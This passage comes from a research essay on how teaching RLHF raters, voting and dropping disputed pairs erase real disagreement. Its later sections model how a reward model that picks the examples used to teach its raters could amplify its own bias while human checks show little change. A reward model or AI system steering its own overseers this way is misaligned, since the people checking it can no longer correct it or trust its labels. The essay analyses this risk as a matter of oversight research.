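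The model cannot represent a careful rater who disagrees with most others. Attention, θ, runs from 0 to 1, and at 0 a rater is guessing. Suppose a rater dislikes flattery and always rejects a kind of gushing answer that 95 per cent of attentive people choose. Her answers are even farther from the expected ones than guesses would be, but θ cannot go below 0, so the model treats her as if she were guessing. Freedman and colleagues' method is similarly limited because it assumes that all teachers share the same underlying values and differ only in reliability and cost. They acknowledge that people's values can differ but leave that problem aside.

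Liu and colleagues also recognise that opinions differ, which is one reason they avoid uncertain pairs. If a golden question pairs a sensible answer with gibberish, almost nobody will fail it because they sincerely prefer the gibberish. A test made of such questions is less circular than one made of disputed pairs, but it also gives very little evidence of how a rater will handle disputed pairs. Someone should still check that each question is easy for reasons other than taste, because a reward model could also give an extreme estimate just because one answer is longer.

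### Accuracy in job appraisal

Employers have a similar problem when they ask managers to rate staff. One solution is frame-of-reference training, which teaches managers what good and bad performance look like on each quality they rate. They practise on examples, such as recordings of people at work, and compare their ratings with experts' ratings. Researchers then measure a manager's accuracy by how close her ratings are to the experts'.

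The word is reasonable when the experts had a better view of the facts. If they watched a recording several times and noticed that a salesman gave a customer the wrong price, a manager who missed it has made an error. But suppose everyone noticed that he interrupted the customer twice, and the experts think this deserves a 3 out of 7 while the manager thinks it deserves a 5. Training can move her to 3, and her measured accuracy will improve. Whether 3 was the right score depends on what the employer wants, or on whether such interruptions lose sales, and the experts' average can't establish either.

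Gold labels for preference pairs raise the same difficulty when they come without evidence that a rater could check.

### The case for grading against the designers' view

Designers can still have good reasons to grade raters against their own answers. A company that wants its chatbot to be brief needs labels that reward brevity, and raters who follow their own preference for long answers won't provide them. The company is also responsible for what its product does. If it wants to apply its own policy, agreement with the policy's writers is the right measure, and a rise from 60 to 80 per cent is a real improvement.

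Leaving raters untrained wouldn't make their labels neutral either. Ouyang and colleagues argue that no system can match everyone's preferences at once, so some people's preferences will count for more. Of the 21 raters who answered a survey by Stiennon and colleagues, 45 per cent were American and 30 per cent Filipino. Being untrained doesn't qualify such a group to speak for users.

People can also read a written policy and object to it. A user who sees the rule "prefer short answers" can complain that it serves her badly when she asks about leaving home. A crowd's habits are much harder to challenge. In the 2019 project, nobody had decided that copied summaries were best, and the extent of the model's copying became clear only when the researchers measured it.

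This is a strong argument, but it covers only what the designers write down, and much of the policy may be in the answer key. Stiennon and colleagues describe a hard pair of summaries of a post by a bride who dreads shopping for a dress without her mother. One summary covered most of her worries but claimed that she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she hadn't quite said. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four raters chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one. The instructions ranked essence above accuracy but gave no firm rule for trading them off. If the researchers marked either summary as correct, raters would learn a rule that isn't in the instructions.

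Designers who defend their policy as open to criticism should publish their worked examples and gold labels along with the guidelines. Otherwise, the people who can object are mainly the raters, who can lose their jobs for disagreeing. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that users can't know who labelled the data or what views influenced those choices, and that chatbot answers can therefore seem to have no author. Designers could easily correct part of that impression by reporting "agreement with our researchers" instead of "accuracy" or "quality".

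## What is lost when taught raters stop disagreeing

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers about moving for a job. Both answers give the correct rent and differ only in tone, and 60 raters prefer the warmer one. The designers also prefer warmth, so they teach it with worked examples, after which 95 raters choose the warmer answer. Any two raters now agree about 90 per cent of the time, up from 52, and the raters also score higher on the designers' gold labels. The chatbot's future users, who were not taught to prefer warmth, still split 60/40.

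### From labels to answers

The lesson widens the gap between the two answers' scores from ln(60/40), or 0.41, to ln(95/5), or 2.94. The effect on the chatbot depends on the last stage of training. If that stage reaches its optimum, it follows a standard rule:

P(answer) ∝ starting P(answer) × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β (beta) is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A smaller β lets the reward change the chatbot more.

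If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer at the start, the odds of warm over blunt become exp(gap / β). With β at 0.5, this is the square of the odds among the raters, so 1.5² = 2.25 before the lesson and 19² = 361 after it. The chatbot would give the warm answer 69 per cent of the time after learning from the original labels and 99.7 per cent of the time after learning from the taught ones. A user who likes blunt answers would get one about once in 360 times instead of about three times in ten. Skipping the reward model by using direct preference optimisation doesn't help, because that method relies on a rearranged form of the same rule. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) write out this form in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*.

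Teaching the raters doesn't always cause the uniformity. A β as small as Stiennon and colleagues' 0.05 would make blunt answers very rare even with the original 60/40 labels. But the teaching can still do harm, because tone competes with other qualities.

Suppose the warm answer now has the wrong rent and the blunt one has the right rent. Suppose also that 90 of 100 raters would choose the correct figure if the tone were the same, which makes accuracy worth 2.20 points. If the points for tone and accuracy simply add up, the accurate answer leads by 1.79 points before the lesson, and the inaccurate answer leads by 0.75 after it. With β back at 0.5, the chatbot would give the correct rent 97 per cent of the time before the lesson and 18 per cent of the time after it, although the lesson was only about tone.

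If a chatbot has no information about who is asking, uniform answers can match users' tastes more often. Giving the warm answer 69 per cent of the time matches the user's taste in 54 per cent of cases, while always giving it matches in 60 per cent. A designer who cares only about the average should therefore prefer the uniform chatbot. But the same 40 per cent of users then never get the answer they prefer, and the average improves only because the designers happened to share the majority's taste. A chatbot can also often infer what someone wants, for instance from a curt question, and designers who want it to adapt need some record that people differ.

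None of this is a loss if the raters' role is extension, since a company that wants a warm chatbot has got one.

### Teaching, dropping and voting

Designers can also remove disagreement after collecting the labels, by dropping disputed pairs or taking a majority vote. To compare these methods, suppose the designers have many pairs like the one above and buy five labels for each from raters who independently choose warmth 60 per cent of the time.

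| What the designers do | Training labels favouring warmth | Score gap | Warm answers from the chatbot (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all five labels | 60% | 0.41 | 69% |
| Keep only the majority label | 68% | 0.77 | 82% |
| Keep only unanimous pairs | 88% | 2.03 | 98% |
| Teach the raters first | 95% | 2.94 | 99.7% |

Dropping disputed pairs removes almost as much of the disagreement as teaching does, and it also discards 91 per cent of the pairs. Voting removes more of the disagreement as the designers hire more raters, though its effect looks mild with five. With 101 raters per pair, as in the jury theorem example, the majority would almost always choose warmth.

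The methods differ most in whether designers who change their minds can recover the disagreement. After a vote, anyone who kept the individual labels can still count the minority. Dropped pairs can be restored if the designers kept a copy. Designers who taught the raters can't recover the disagreement, because the raters never gave the labels they would have given without the lesson.

HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from Nvidia, shows why old records are worth keeping. Its makers originally left out samples on which raters disagreed strongly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) were interested in those samples for their paper *Diverging Preferences*. With help from the datasets' creators, they released the individual labels for HelpSteer2 and another dataset, MultiPref. Previously, only combined labels were available for both.

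### What raters disagree about

Not all disagreement between raters is worth preserving. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, which comes from causes such as inattention and unclear guidelines, from signal, which arises when people have to draw on their own beliefs and experiences. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) adds that causes of disagreement can interact, since people from different groups may read the same ambiguous sentence in systematically different ways. It also separates systematic from random variation, because a model can learn only the systematic kind.

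Zhang and colleagues measured how often raters disagree in two sets of real preference data. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The researchers counted a pair as disputed if raters preferred different answers, unless every rater either had only a slight preference or called it a tie. Raters disputed 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2.

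The researchers then read samples of disputed pairs and worked out why people might have disagreed. A pair could have several causes.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
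| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, someone had asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer used 356 words and the other 53. It is hard to call either preference a mistake without knowing how much the person wanted to read. In another pair, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described itself as one, while the other imitated the server's command prompt.

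Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes. This is plausible, but the researchers assigned the causes from their own reading of the pairs. Two answers nearly always differ in length, so a careless click could look like a difference of taste. The researchers also disagreed with each other about the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6 in both datasets. Disagreements over pairs with errors don't always come from carelessness, though, because two raters can notice the same error and disagree about how much it matters.

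Removing careless raters doesn't necessarily remove much disagreement. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They removed 19 for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, and the other 104 still disagreed a great deal. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet fully separate sincere differences from leftover noise.

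They also compared the crowd with in-house safety experts, whose gold label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34 per cent of conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30 per cent, while the reverse happened in only 4 per cent. Teaching the crowd to match the experts would therefore mostly push its labels towards "unsafe". That may be right if the experts see dangers that others miss, but designers who looked only at labels from the taught raters would not learn that the public was more permissive.

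The results can also depend on whom designers ask. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the answers, and gave them no guidelines on what made an answer good. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher in Africa. In the US sample, the most popular model had only a 45 per cent chance of being someone's first choice when it appeared with three others. People chose their own topics, so part of the variation reflects what they talked about. The models are now old, but there is no obvious reason to expect people to agree about newer ones.

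### When trained experts disagree

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mental health experts would agree once they had discussed the task. Three psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the rating scales, practising on examples and discussing their differences. They then rated 360 answers that four language models had given to invented users, some of whom mentioned suicide, delusions or eating disorders. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model wrote it.

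The psychiatrists' agreement was still poor. The researchers measured it with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in marks that comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between the raters or other error. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. The psychiatrists also disagreed more about answers that risked encouraging suicide than about answers that risked punishing behaviour related to ADHD (p = 0.022).

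The clearest dispute was over "boundaries", meaning how well an answer conveyed the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. In interviews afterward, she said she gave high marks only when an answer reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Her colleague thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

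The psychiatrists' interviews also revealed broader differences. One first asked whether an answer could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold answer would make a person close the chat and never try again. The third emphasised that an answer suited to one culture might be wrong for another. Jafari and colleagues describe these as coherent clinical philosophies and point out that an average of the marks may match none of them. If one psychiatrist gives an answer a 4 for boundaries and another gives it a 2, a reward model trained on the average is trained to give it a 3, a score neither psychiatrist thinks is right.

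This case also shows how easily designers could mistake a principle for carelessness. The psychiatrist gave nearly everything a 2, and Aroyo and colleagues removed raters for similar behaviour. Without the interviews, designers might have thought the psychiatrist had stopped reading.

The instructions could probably have settled the argument about boundaries with one sentence stating whether an answer must mention that it comes from an AI. Agreement would have risen, much as it did when Röttger and colleagues gave people detailed guidelines. But whoever wrote that sentence would have been choosing between two defensible views of what a chatbot owes a person in distress, and the resulting labels would show three psychiatrists in agreement with no sign of that choice.

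Jafari and colleagues suspect that agreement after longer calibration would mostly have measured conformity to the group. They didn't test this by calibrating other psychiatrists for longer, and three people can't represent a profession. Each psychiatrist also rated each answer only once, so the study can't show how consistent their own ratings were. The pattern in the boundaries marks is too regular to be random, but some of the other disagreement could be ordinary inconsistency.

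### When more than one answer is acceptable

Someone who prefers a warm answer to a blunt one may still find the blunt one acceptable. A preference label can't record this, because it shows only which answer was preferred. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 20 Malaysians to mark answers as acceptable or unacceptable, with no limit on how many they could accept. The study covered 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three AI-written answers, which three people judged.

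The researchers illustrate the problem with the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which includes Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. Both answers can be reasonable, and a system that rewards only the more popular one would treat the other as a failure.

For 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two of the three answers were acceptable to a majority of their judges. The researchers use the term "hidden consensus" for the majority-backed answers that a system that picks one winner would discard.

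The 79 per cent figure doesn't by itself show that participants shared views about particular answers, because their general willingness to accept answers is enough to explain it. Participants accepted about 65 per cent of all the answers. If each judgment had been an independent draw with a 65 per cent chance of "acceptable", at least two of the three judges would have accepted a given answer about 72 per cent of the time, and about 80 per cent of prompts would have had two or more such answers. The written reasons are better evidence of shared views. For a prompt about a village proverb, for example, two of the three judges accepted an answer that read the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult, although all three had accepted another answer.

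Even so, the study found that participants accepted more than one answer to a prompt in 70 per cent of cases, which forced choices hide. If all 100 raters in the tone example would accept both answers, a chatbot that is always warm does less harm than the 60/40 split suggests, because it gives the minority their second choice rather than something they reject. If the 40 can't stand the warm answer, it does more harm than the split suggests. To find out which is true, designers would have to ask raters which answers they accept as well as which they prefer, and do so before the raters are taught.

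### The case for consistent labels

Lin and colleagues argue that reward models learn better from pairs with large and consistent differences in quality. Most datasets have one label per pair. If 95 per cent of people prefer one answer, a single label will nearly always match the majority, but if only 60 per cent do, it will contradict the majority four times in ten. More labels would help, but the researchers calculate that estimating a 60/40 split to within ten percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes 93 labels, which few designers could afford for every pair.

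They train a first reward model on all the data, measure the gap between the scores it gives the two answers in each pair, and train a second model only on the pairs with the largest gaps. They tried this with three language models on Anthropic's data about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 then compared the chatbots' answers with the ones that raters had originally preferred. A chatbot based on Llama 2 won 80 per cent of these comparisons when its reward model had used all the data, and 90 per cent when it had used the 60 per cent of pairs with the largest gaps. The other two chatbots improved from 65 to 70 per cent and from 64 to 75 per cent. These are the best results for each method, so they may overstate the filter's benefit somewhat, but random samples of the same size generally did worse than filtered ones.

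The researchers also report that the filtered reward models had higher "calibrated accuracy", which is the average probability that a model gives to the answer people chose. This can rise even if the model gets no more pairs right. Ordinary accuracy, which is how often the model picks the answer people chose, stayed about the same.

For example, suppose a reward model picks the human choice on 70 per cent of test pairs. If its score gaps are all 0.41, it gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 0.60, and its calibrated accuracy is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.54. If the gaps are all 2.94, that probability rises to 0.95 and the calibrated accuracy to 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68, although the model still picks the same answers. The usual training loss is worse with the larger gaps, 0.93 against 0.63, because the model gives a probability of 0.95 to the answer the human rejected in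 the other 30 per cent of pairs.

The improved win rates are more impressive, but they measure GPT-4's preferences. In a test on 512 training pairs, GPT-4's choice matched the human label 83 per cent of the time in the fifth with the largest gaps, and less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest. So the filter kept the kind of pair on which GPT-4's choices usually matched the human labels, and GPT-4 then judged the results. The win rates are useful if GPT-4's judgment is the target, but they don't show that users would prefer the filtered chatbot, especially the users whose preferences produced the small gaps.

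The filter also used a reward model's scores rather than disagreement among people, so the study is only indirect evidence about disputed pairs. Greater consistency helped only up to a point, and performance generally fell when the researchers kept less than 50 to 60 per cent of the data. They attribute this to the reward model learning "a relatively simplified preference".

Still, Lin and colleagues are right that some labels only add noise, and teaching can remove it. Suppose everyone who pays attention prefers the warm answer, but 80 of the 100 raters click at random. About 40 of them will choose the warm answer, and adding the 20 attentive raters gives the same 60/40 split. If the lesson gets all but ten raters to pay attention, the split becomes 95/5. The lesson has revealed a preference that everyone shared, so the larger reward gap is closer to the truth. The labels before and after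 are identical to those in the harmful case, so designers need other evidence to distinguish the two, such as reading times or whether raters repeat their answers.

### Keeping the spread of views

The simplest alternative to voting is to train the reward model on every rater's label. In theory, this gives the 60/40 pair its proper gap of 0.41. But when Zhang and colleagues tried it, the reward models gave disputed pairs gaps similar to those for pairs people agreed on.

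The researchers measured this by treating a small gap between a reward model's scores for two responses as a sign that people would disagree about them. They then calculated how often this method ranked a disputed pair as more divisive than an undisputed one. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.50 expected from guessing.

A distributional reward model gives each answer a range of scores instead of one number. In one version, the model predicts the average and spread of a bell curve for each answer. The difference between two answers' scores then has its own curve. The researchers treat a difference of less than 0.5 as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. They train the model to match the share of raters who gave each label.

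This can separate cases that an ordinary reward model would treat as identical. Suppose raters' scores favour the warm answer by an average of 0.5 on one pair, with a standard deviation of 2, and by an average of 0.1 on another, with a standard deviation of 0.4. On either pair, a rater has a 60 per cent chance of scoring the warm answer higher. But on the first pair, 31 per cent of raters strongly prefer the warm answer and 16 per cent strongly prefer the blunt one. On the second, 77 per cent would call it a tie. Designers might reasonably have the chatbot ask the user in the first case and pick either answer in the second.

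In tests on 500 new pairs from each dataset, this model predicted raters' choices about as well as the best ordinary one, with 66 per cent accuracy on MultiPref and 68 per cent on HelpSteer2. It was better at finding disputed pairs, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Another version, which predicts how many raters would give an answer each mark from 1 to 5, scored 0.65 for finding disputed pairs on HelpSteer2 but was about two points less accurate at predicting choices. Keeping the spread of views therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all, in these tests, but the models still often missed disputed pairs.

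The method needs several raters per pair, so a fixed budget of labels covers a fifth as many pairs with five raters as with one. It also needs raters who haven't all been taught to judge the same way. If the designers' teaching has already led the raters to split 95/5, the model will learn that narrow spread.

Knowing that people disagree doesn't settle how a chatbot should respond. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing disputed pairs or treating them specially during training, but removing them would again lose the information they contain. Asking the user what she wants is often sensible, but current chatbot tests can score it poorly. When the researchers had an AI judge score responses to ambiguous requests out of 10, those that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94.

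Jafari and colleagues propose a more direct record for experts, in which they would state their clinical philosophy before they start and it would be stored with each rating. A crisis line could then train its system on ratings from psychiatrists whose approach suits its callers. The designers of a general chatbot can't choose so easily, since the next user could be idly curious or in danger. They would still have to decide which philosophy the chatbot should follow when the user's situation is unclear, but they could see what psychiatrists with other philosophies would have wanted.

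## When the reward model chooses the examples that teach its raters

So far, people have supplied the lessons, but a reward model could supply them instead. Machine teaching needs a target rule before it can pick examples. A reward model can serve as that rule because it gives a preferred answer for any pair, so nobody has to write a policy or judge hundreds of comparisons by hand.

The result would be a loop. Designers would train a reward model on some initial labels, and an algorithm would use the model's scores to pick a teaching set. Raters would learn from that set, and the designers would train the next reward model on the labels those raters give. The algorithm would then use the new model's scores to pick the next teaching set.

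Suppose the first reward model slightly overrates warmth, perhaps because the warm answers in its data also happened to be more accurate. The examples it chooses for teaching raters will then include a few too many in which the warmer answer wins. Raters will learn to favor warmth, and the next model will learn from their labels that people want it. Designers who write the examples and decide the correct labels themselves at least have a fairly stable view, but when each new reward model chooses the examples, the standard can shift every round.

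### Pairs, answers and reasons

How circular the process becomes depends on what raters get from the reward model. It might only select the pairs, leaving people to judge them without seeing its scores. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a similar process. Before each new round of training, people made their own comparisons of the latest chatbot's answers, which the developers used to keep the reward model accurate.

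Selection can still hide a reward model's mistakes. For example, a model might score 10,000 pairs, giving close scores on 1,000 of them and, on another 500, a much higher score to the answer people would reject. If raters label only the close pairs, they will find none of those 500 mistakes. A random sample of 400 from all 10,000 pairs would contain about 20 of them.

The circularity is much greater if raters also see which answer the reward model scores higher, whether in worked examples or as a suggestion on the pair they are judging. Each label then partly copies the model's output, yet the next model learns from it as if it were independent evidence.

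Giving raters a reason for a label can spread an error further. A rater who learns only that answer B won may treat it as a single case, but if the lesson adds "because it acknowledges how hard it is to leave friends", she has a rule she can apply to hundreds of other pairs. A reason can also help her catch the error, but only if it concerns something she can check, such as the rent, rather than kindness.

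*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving raters AI-written critiques, but warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. Always deferring would remove the benefit of having a human rater.

### A toy model of the drift

A small calculation illustrates why the loop could be hard to detect, but it does not estimate what happens in any real project.

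Let h be the score gap between the warm and the blunt answer that untaught raters' labels would imply, and let m be the gap in the current reward model. Teaching pulls the raters' labels towards the model, so that they imply a gap of

(1 − k)h + km

If k is 0, raters ignore the lesson, and if k is 1, they copy the model. Training then adds a small bias, b, so the next model has

new m = (1 − k)h + km + b

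The loop settles when the new m equals the old one. Solving for m gives

m = h + b / (1 − k)

If b is 0.1, a model that learns from untaught raters is always off by 0.1. If k is 0.8, the error starts at 0.10 and grows to 0.18 in the second round, 0.24 in the third and 0.45 in the tenth, before settling at 0.5. If k is 1, the error grows by 0.1 every round without limit.

At k = 0.8 the labels drift too, settling at h + 0.4, so the gap between the labels and the model trained on them is 0.1. The gap is also 0.1 when k is 0. If untaught raters choose the warm answer 60 per cent of the time, a model trained on their labels predicts 62 per cent. In the taught loop, raters end up choosing it 69 per cent of the time and the model predicts 71 per cent. A designer who monitors only how well the model matches its raters sees a difference of about two points in both cases.

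Teaching also makes the raters look more consistent. If their untaught views are scattered around h, a lesson with k at 0.8 shrinks the scatter to a fifth of its original size, while the model's error becomes five times as large.

The calculation assumes that b always has the same direction. If b varied randomly around zero, the errors would partly cancel, and at k = 0.8 their typical size would be only 1.7 times their size without teaching. The loop is therefore mainly a danger when training has a persistent bias, such as a preference for length. The calculation also holds k and h fixed, though raters may come to trust the reward model more, or stop trusting it when its advice becomes strange.

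### Reward models that label their own data

Researchers have built such loops without raters. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, trained a reward model on 15 per cent of a labelled dataset and had it score the rest. They kept pairs in which the model gave one answer more than a 55 per cent chance of being good and the other less than 45 per cent, then retrained it on those pairs. Once too few such pairs remained, they switched to pairs whose two probabilities were far apart, and stopped when those ran out.

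They report an average improvement of 7.88 per cent over models trained on only the initial human labels. The final models came close to those trained on all the human labels, and sometimes beat them. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar cycle with a confidence threshold and reports results comparable to training on the same amount of labelled data.

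The toy model also covers this case. If a fifth of the labels come from independent people and the rest copy the model being trained, the average label is the same as if every rater had a k of 0.8. These models ran for a limited number of rounds on only their most confident labels, and they may have had little persistent bias to amplify, which could explain why they didn't drift badly. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that more rounds of similar data help less and less, and can make the model worse. The results are good evidence that a model's own labels can be useful for a while, but they don't show that the process is safe to continue indefinitely.

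Improvement and drift can also happen together. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) analyses a system that adds some human-labelled examples and some model-labelled ones before each retraining. Retraining made its classifiers more accurate but more biased, so a rising accuracy score doesn't rule out growing bias.

One advantage of self-labelling over teaching raters is that readers can tell from the records where each label came from. If the model labelled four-fifths of a dataset, anyone can find that in the documentation. Labels from taught raters all count as human, however much of the judgment came from the model.

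*Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) used a single reward model to find unclear user prompts, decide whether a rewritten prompt had produced good enough answers, and assign the final preference labels. Chatbots trained on the resulting data generally did better on outside tests, and the researchers also tried a different reward model. But any quality that the reward model wrongly favoured could affect all three steps.

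### Sending people to the model's mistakes

Two projects use a reward model to decide where human effort should go. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a general-purpose language model to label every pair and trains a reward model on those labels. It then ranks the pairs by how far the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one.

Suppose the language model usually chose the answer with the correct rent but chose the wrong one in one pair. The reward model will have learned to favour correct rents, so it will score the rejected answer in that pair higher, and the pair will fall to the bottom of the ranking. The method keeps labels from the top of the ranking and sends a selection from near the bottom to people. It reverses labels at the very bottom, where the conflict is strongest, without asking anyone. The researchers then retrain the reward model and repeat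 the process.

On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and a set of Reddit summaries, Xu and colleagues report matching the quality of full human labelling with only 6 to 7 per cent of the human work. The people in their study judged the selected pairs and did not learn from the model's choices.

But the ranking finds labels that conflict with the general pattern, so it can miss a consistent error, which is part of that pattern. If the language model always labelled the warmer response as better, the reward model would learn to do the same, and those pairs would be at the top, where people rarely look. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people judge a sample from the top before starting. The sample is less than 0.1 per cent of the data, or under 100 pairs in a set of 100,000. That should reveal a large mismatch, but it could easily miss a bias of a few percentage points.

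The labels that Xu and colleagues reversed came from a language model. Automatically reversing human labels would be riskier, because it could erase sincere minority views and deliberate exceptions.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* looks for errors by comparing the reward model's predictions with human-verified labels. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the answer people chose. If p is 0.5 or less, the method retrieves eight similar pairs for further labelling. Otherwise it retrieves 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, which is three when p is 0.7 and one when p is 0.9. A confident mistake therefore leads to the maximum of eight pairs, provided that the human-verified set contains a similar mistake.

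Language models label the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples, so at this stage people teach the models. The researchers ran eight rounds of the process before expanding the collection automatically.

But the human labels weren't entirely independent. For each pair, a language model had written notes on what a good answer needed and a guideline for judging that pair. People checked and edited the notes. They could use AI assistants but weren't allowed to rely on AI completely, and they were responsible for the final choice. The models wrote their notes from records that already listed one answer as chosen, so a guideline might sometimes have been a justification for the existing label. This is probably the closest published practice to giving preference raters a model's reasons.

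### What people do with a model's suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much AI suggestions change labels when there is no single right answer. In the study, 410 people tagged quotes from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccine decisions in New York. Five people read each quote. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw tags from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, an open model.

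When readers saw no suggestions, their majority picks included 40 per cent of the tags GPT-4 had proposed for the New York quotes. When they could see the proposals, this rose to between 81 and 87 per cent, depending on how the page displayed them. Telling people that the tags came from AI did not prevent the shift. The suggestions didn't save people time, but people felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without, so they hadn't just stopped reading.

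GPT-4's suggestions changed what someone would conclude from the data. In the unaided labels, "basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for vaccine choices, with four mentions. With the suggestions, it had 19 and tied for second most common.

GPT-4's suggestions also made its tagging look much better. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of its tags that were right with the share of the right tags it found, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's tags were the same in both comparisons. If designers had collected only the assisted labels, they would have reported 0.79 as agreement with human judgment.

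Majority votes exaggerate changes in individual choices, so k for an individual is probably lower than the 0.75 suggested by the overlap, which moved roughly three-quarters of the way from 40 to 100 per cent. If five people choose independently and each one's chance of picking a tag rises from 45 to 70 per cent, the chance that a majority picks it rises from 41 to 84 per cent. In that case, k for an individual would be about 0.45, and the final error in the toy model would be 0.18 instead of 0.5. These people also saw suggestions on the items they were labelling, and a separate lesson might affect them less.

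Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, came closer to testing a lesson. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers answered "sad" 65 per cent of the time.

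A new group of people then judged faces, saw the network's answer and had a chance to change their own. When the network disagreed with them, they switched about a third of the time. More importantly, their first answers also changed, although they gave these before seeing the network's answer for each face. They said "sad" 49.9 per cent of the time before working with the network, 56.3 per cent on average while working with it, and 61.4 per cent in the last block. The average had moved about 40 per cent of the way to the network's own rate, and the last block 75 per cent. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change.

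The experiment used half-second judgments about faces, which had correct answers and are very different from comparisons between two pieces of advice. But it shows that people can absorb a model's bias and apply it to new material, which is what a teaching set is supposed to make them do.

Showing raters a model's reasons can make them defer to it more. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw a model's judgment with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on examples where the model was wrong (p < 0.001). Showing two outputs with contrasting judgments seemed to reduce the problem.

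Telling people to check the model may not be enough. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that an AI system was usually but not always right. In one study, people became more confident in its answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. In another, with 192 participants, half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not improve overall accuracy, but it helped when the model was wrong. Participants could look for a correct answer to each of these questions, whereas raters looking for a mistake in a model's taste would have less evidence to judge by.

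### The experiment that seems to be missing

No published study appears to have run the whole loop with people giving preference labels, in which researchers teach raters with examples a model chose, retrain the model on the raters' labels, and then use it to teach again. Glickman and Sharot's experiment stopped after the network had influenced the second group, without training the network on that group's answers.

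Some studies include parts of the loop. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), people corrected a text classifier over three rounds. The researchers kept the classifier unchanged to isolate the effect of giving feedback, but participants believed it was learning from them. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024) probably comes closest to the full loop. It presents a theory of models that learn from decisions people made with an earlier model's help, along with what it calls a first empirical step. But it assumes that each round can be measured against a fixed truth, such as a patient's real diagnosis.

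The idea that such loops could be harmful isn't new. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) warned that people labelling medical notes might accept poor suggestions, and that training the system on their labels could create a feedback loop. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023), which is mostly about recommendation systems, said a proper study would have to record what the system recommended in each round, how people reacted, and how their choices changed the system when it was retrained.

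*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, the delivery-van study, comes closest to teaching raters for a model's benefit, although it taught them a rule and not a reward model's verdicts. Part of its rationale would also suit the loop. The paper argues that, even with a perfect description of how people choose, designers might want them to choose by another rule because it makes learning simpler or requires less data. That aim is sensible when the underlying reward stays fixed, as it did in the van game, but with chatbots nobody can confirm that it has.

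### The case for letting the model teach

Human labels contain many errors that a model might catch. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that preference datasets include incorrect and ambiguous labels, and that most of the data show only weak preferences. If a rater chooses the answer with the correct rent 19 times and then chooses one with the wrong rent, the last choice is probably a slip. A model could find that slip among thousands of labels far more easily than a supervisor could.

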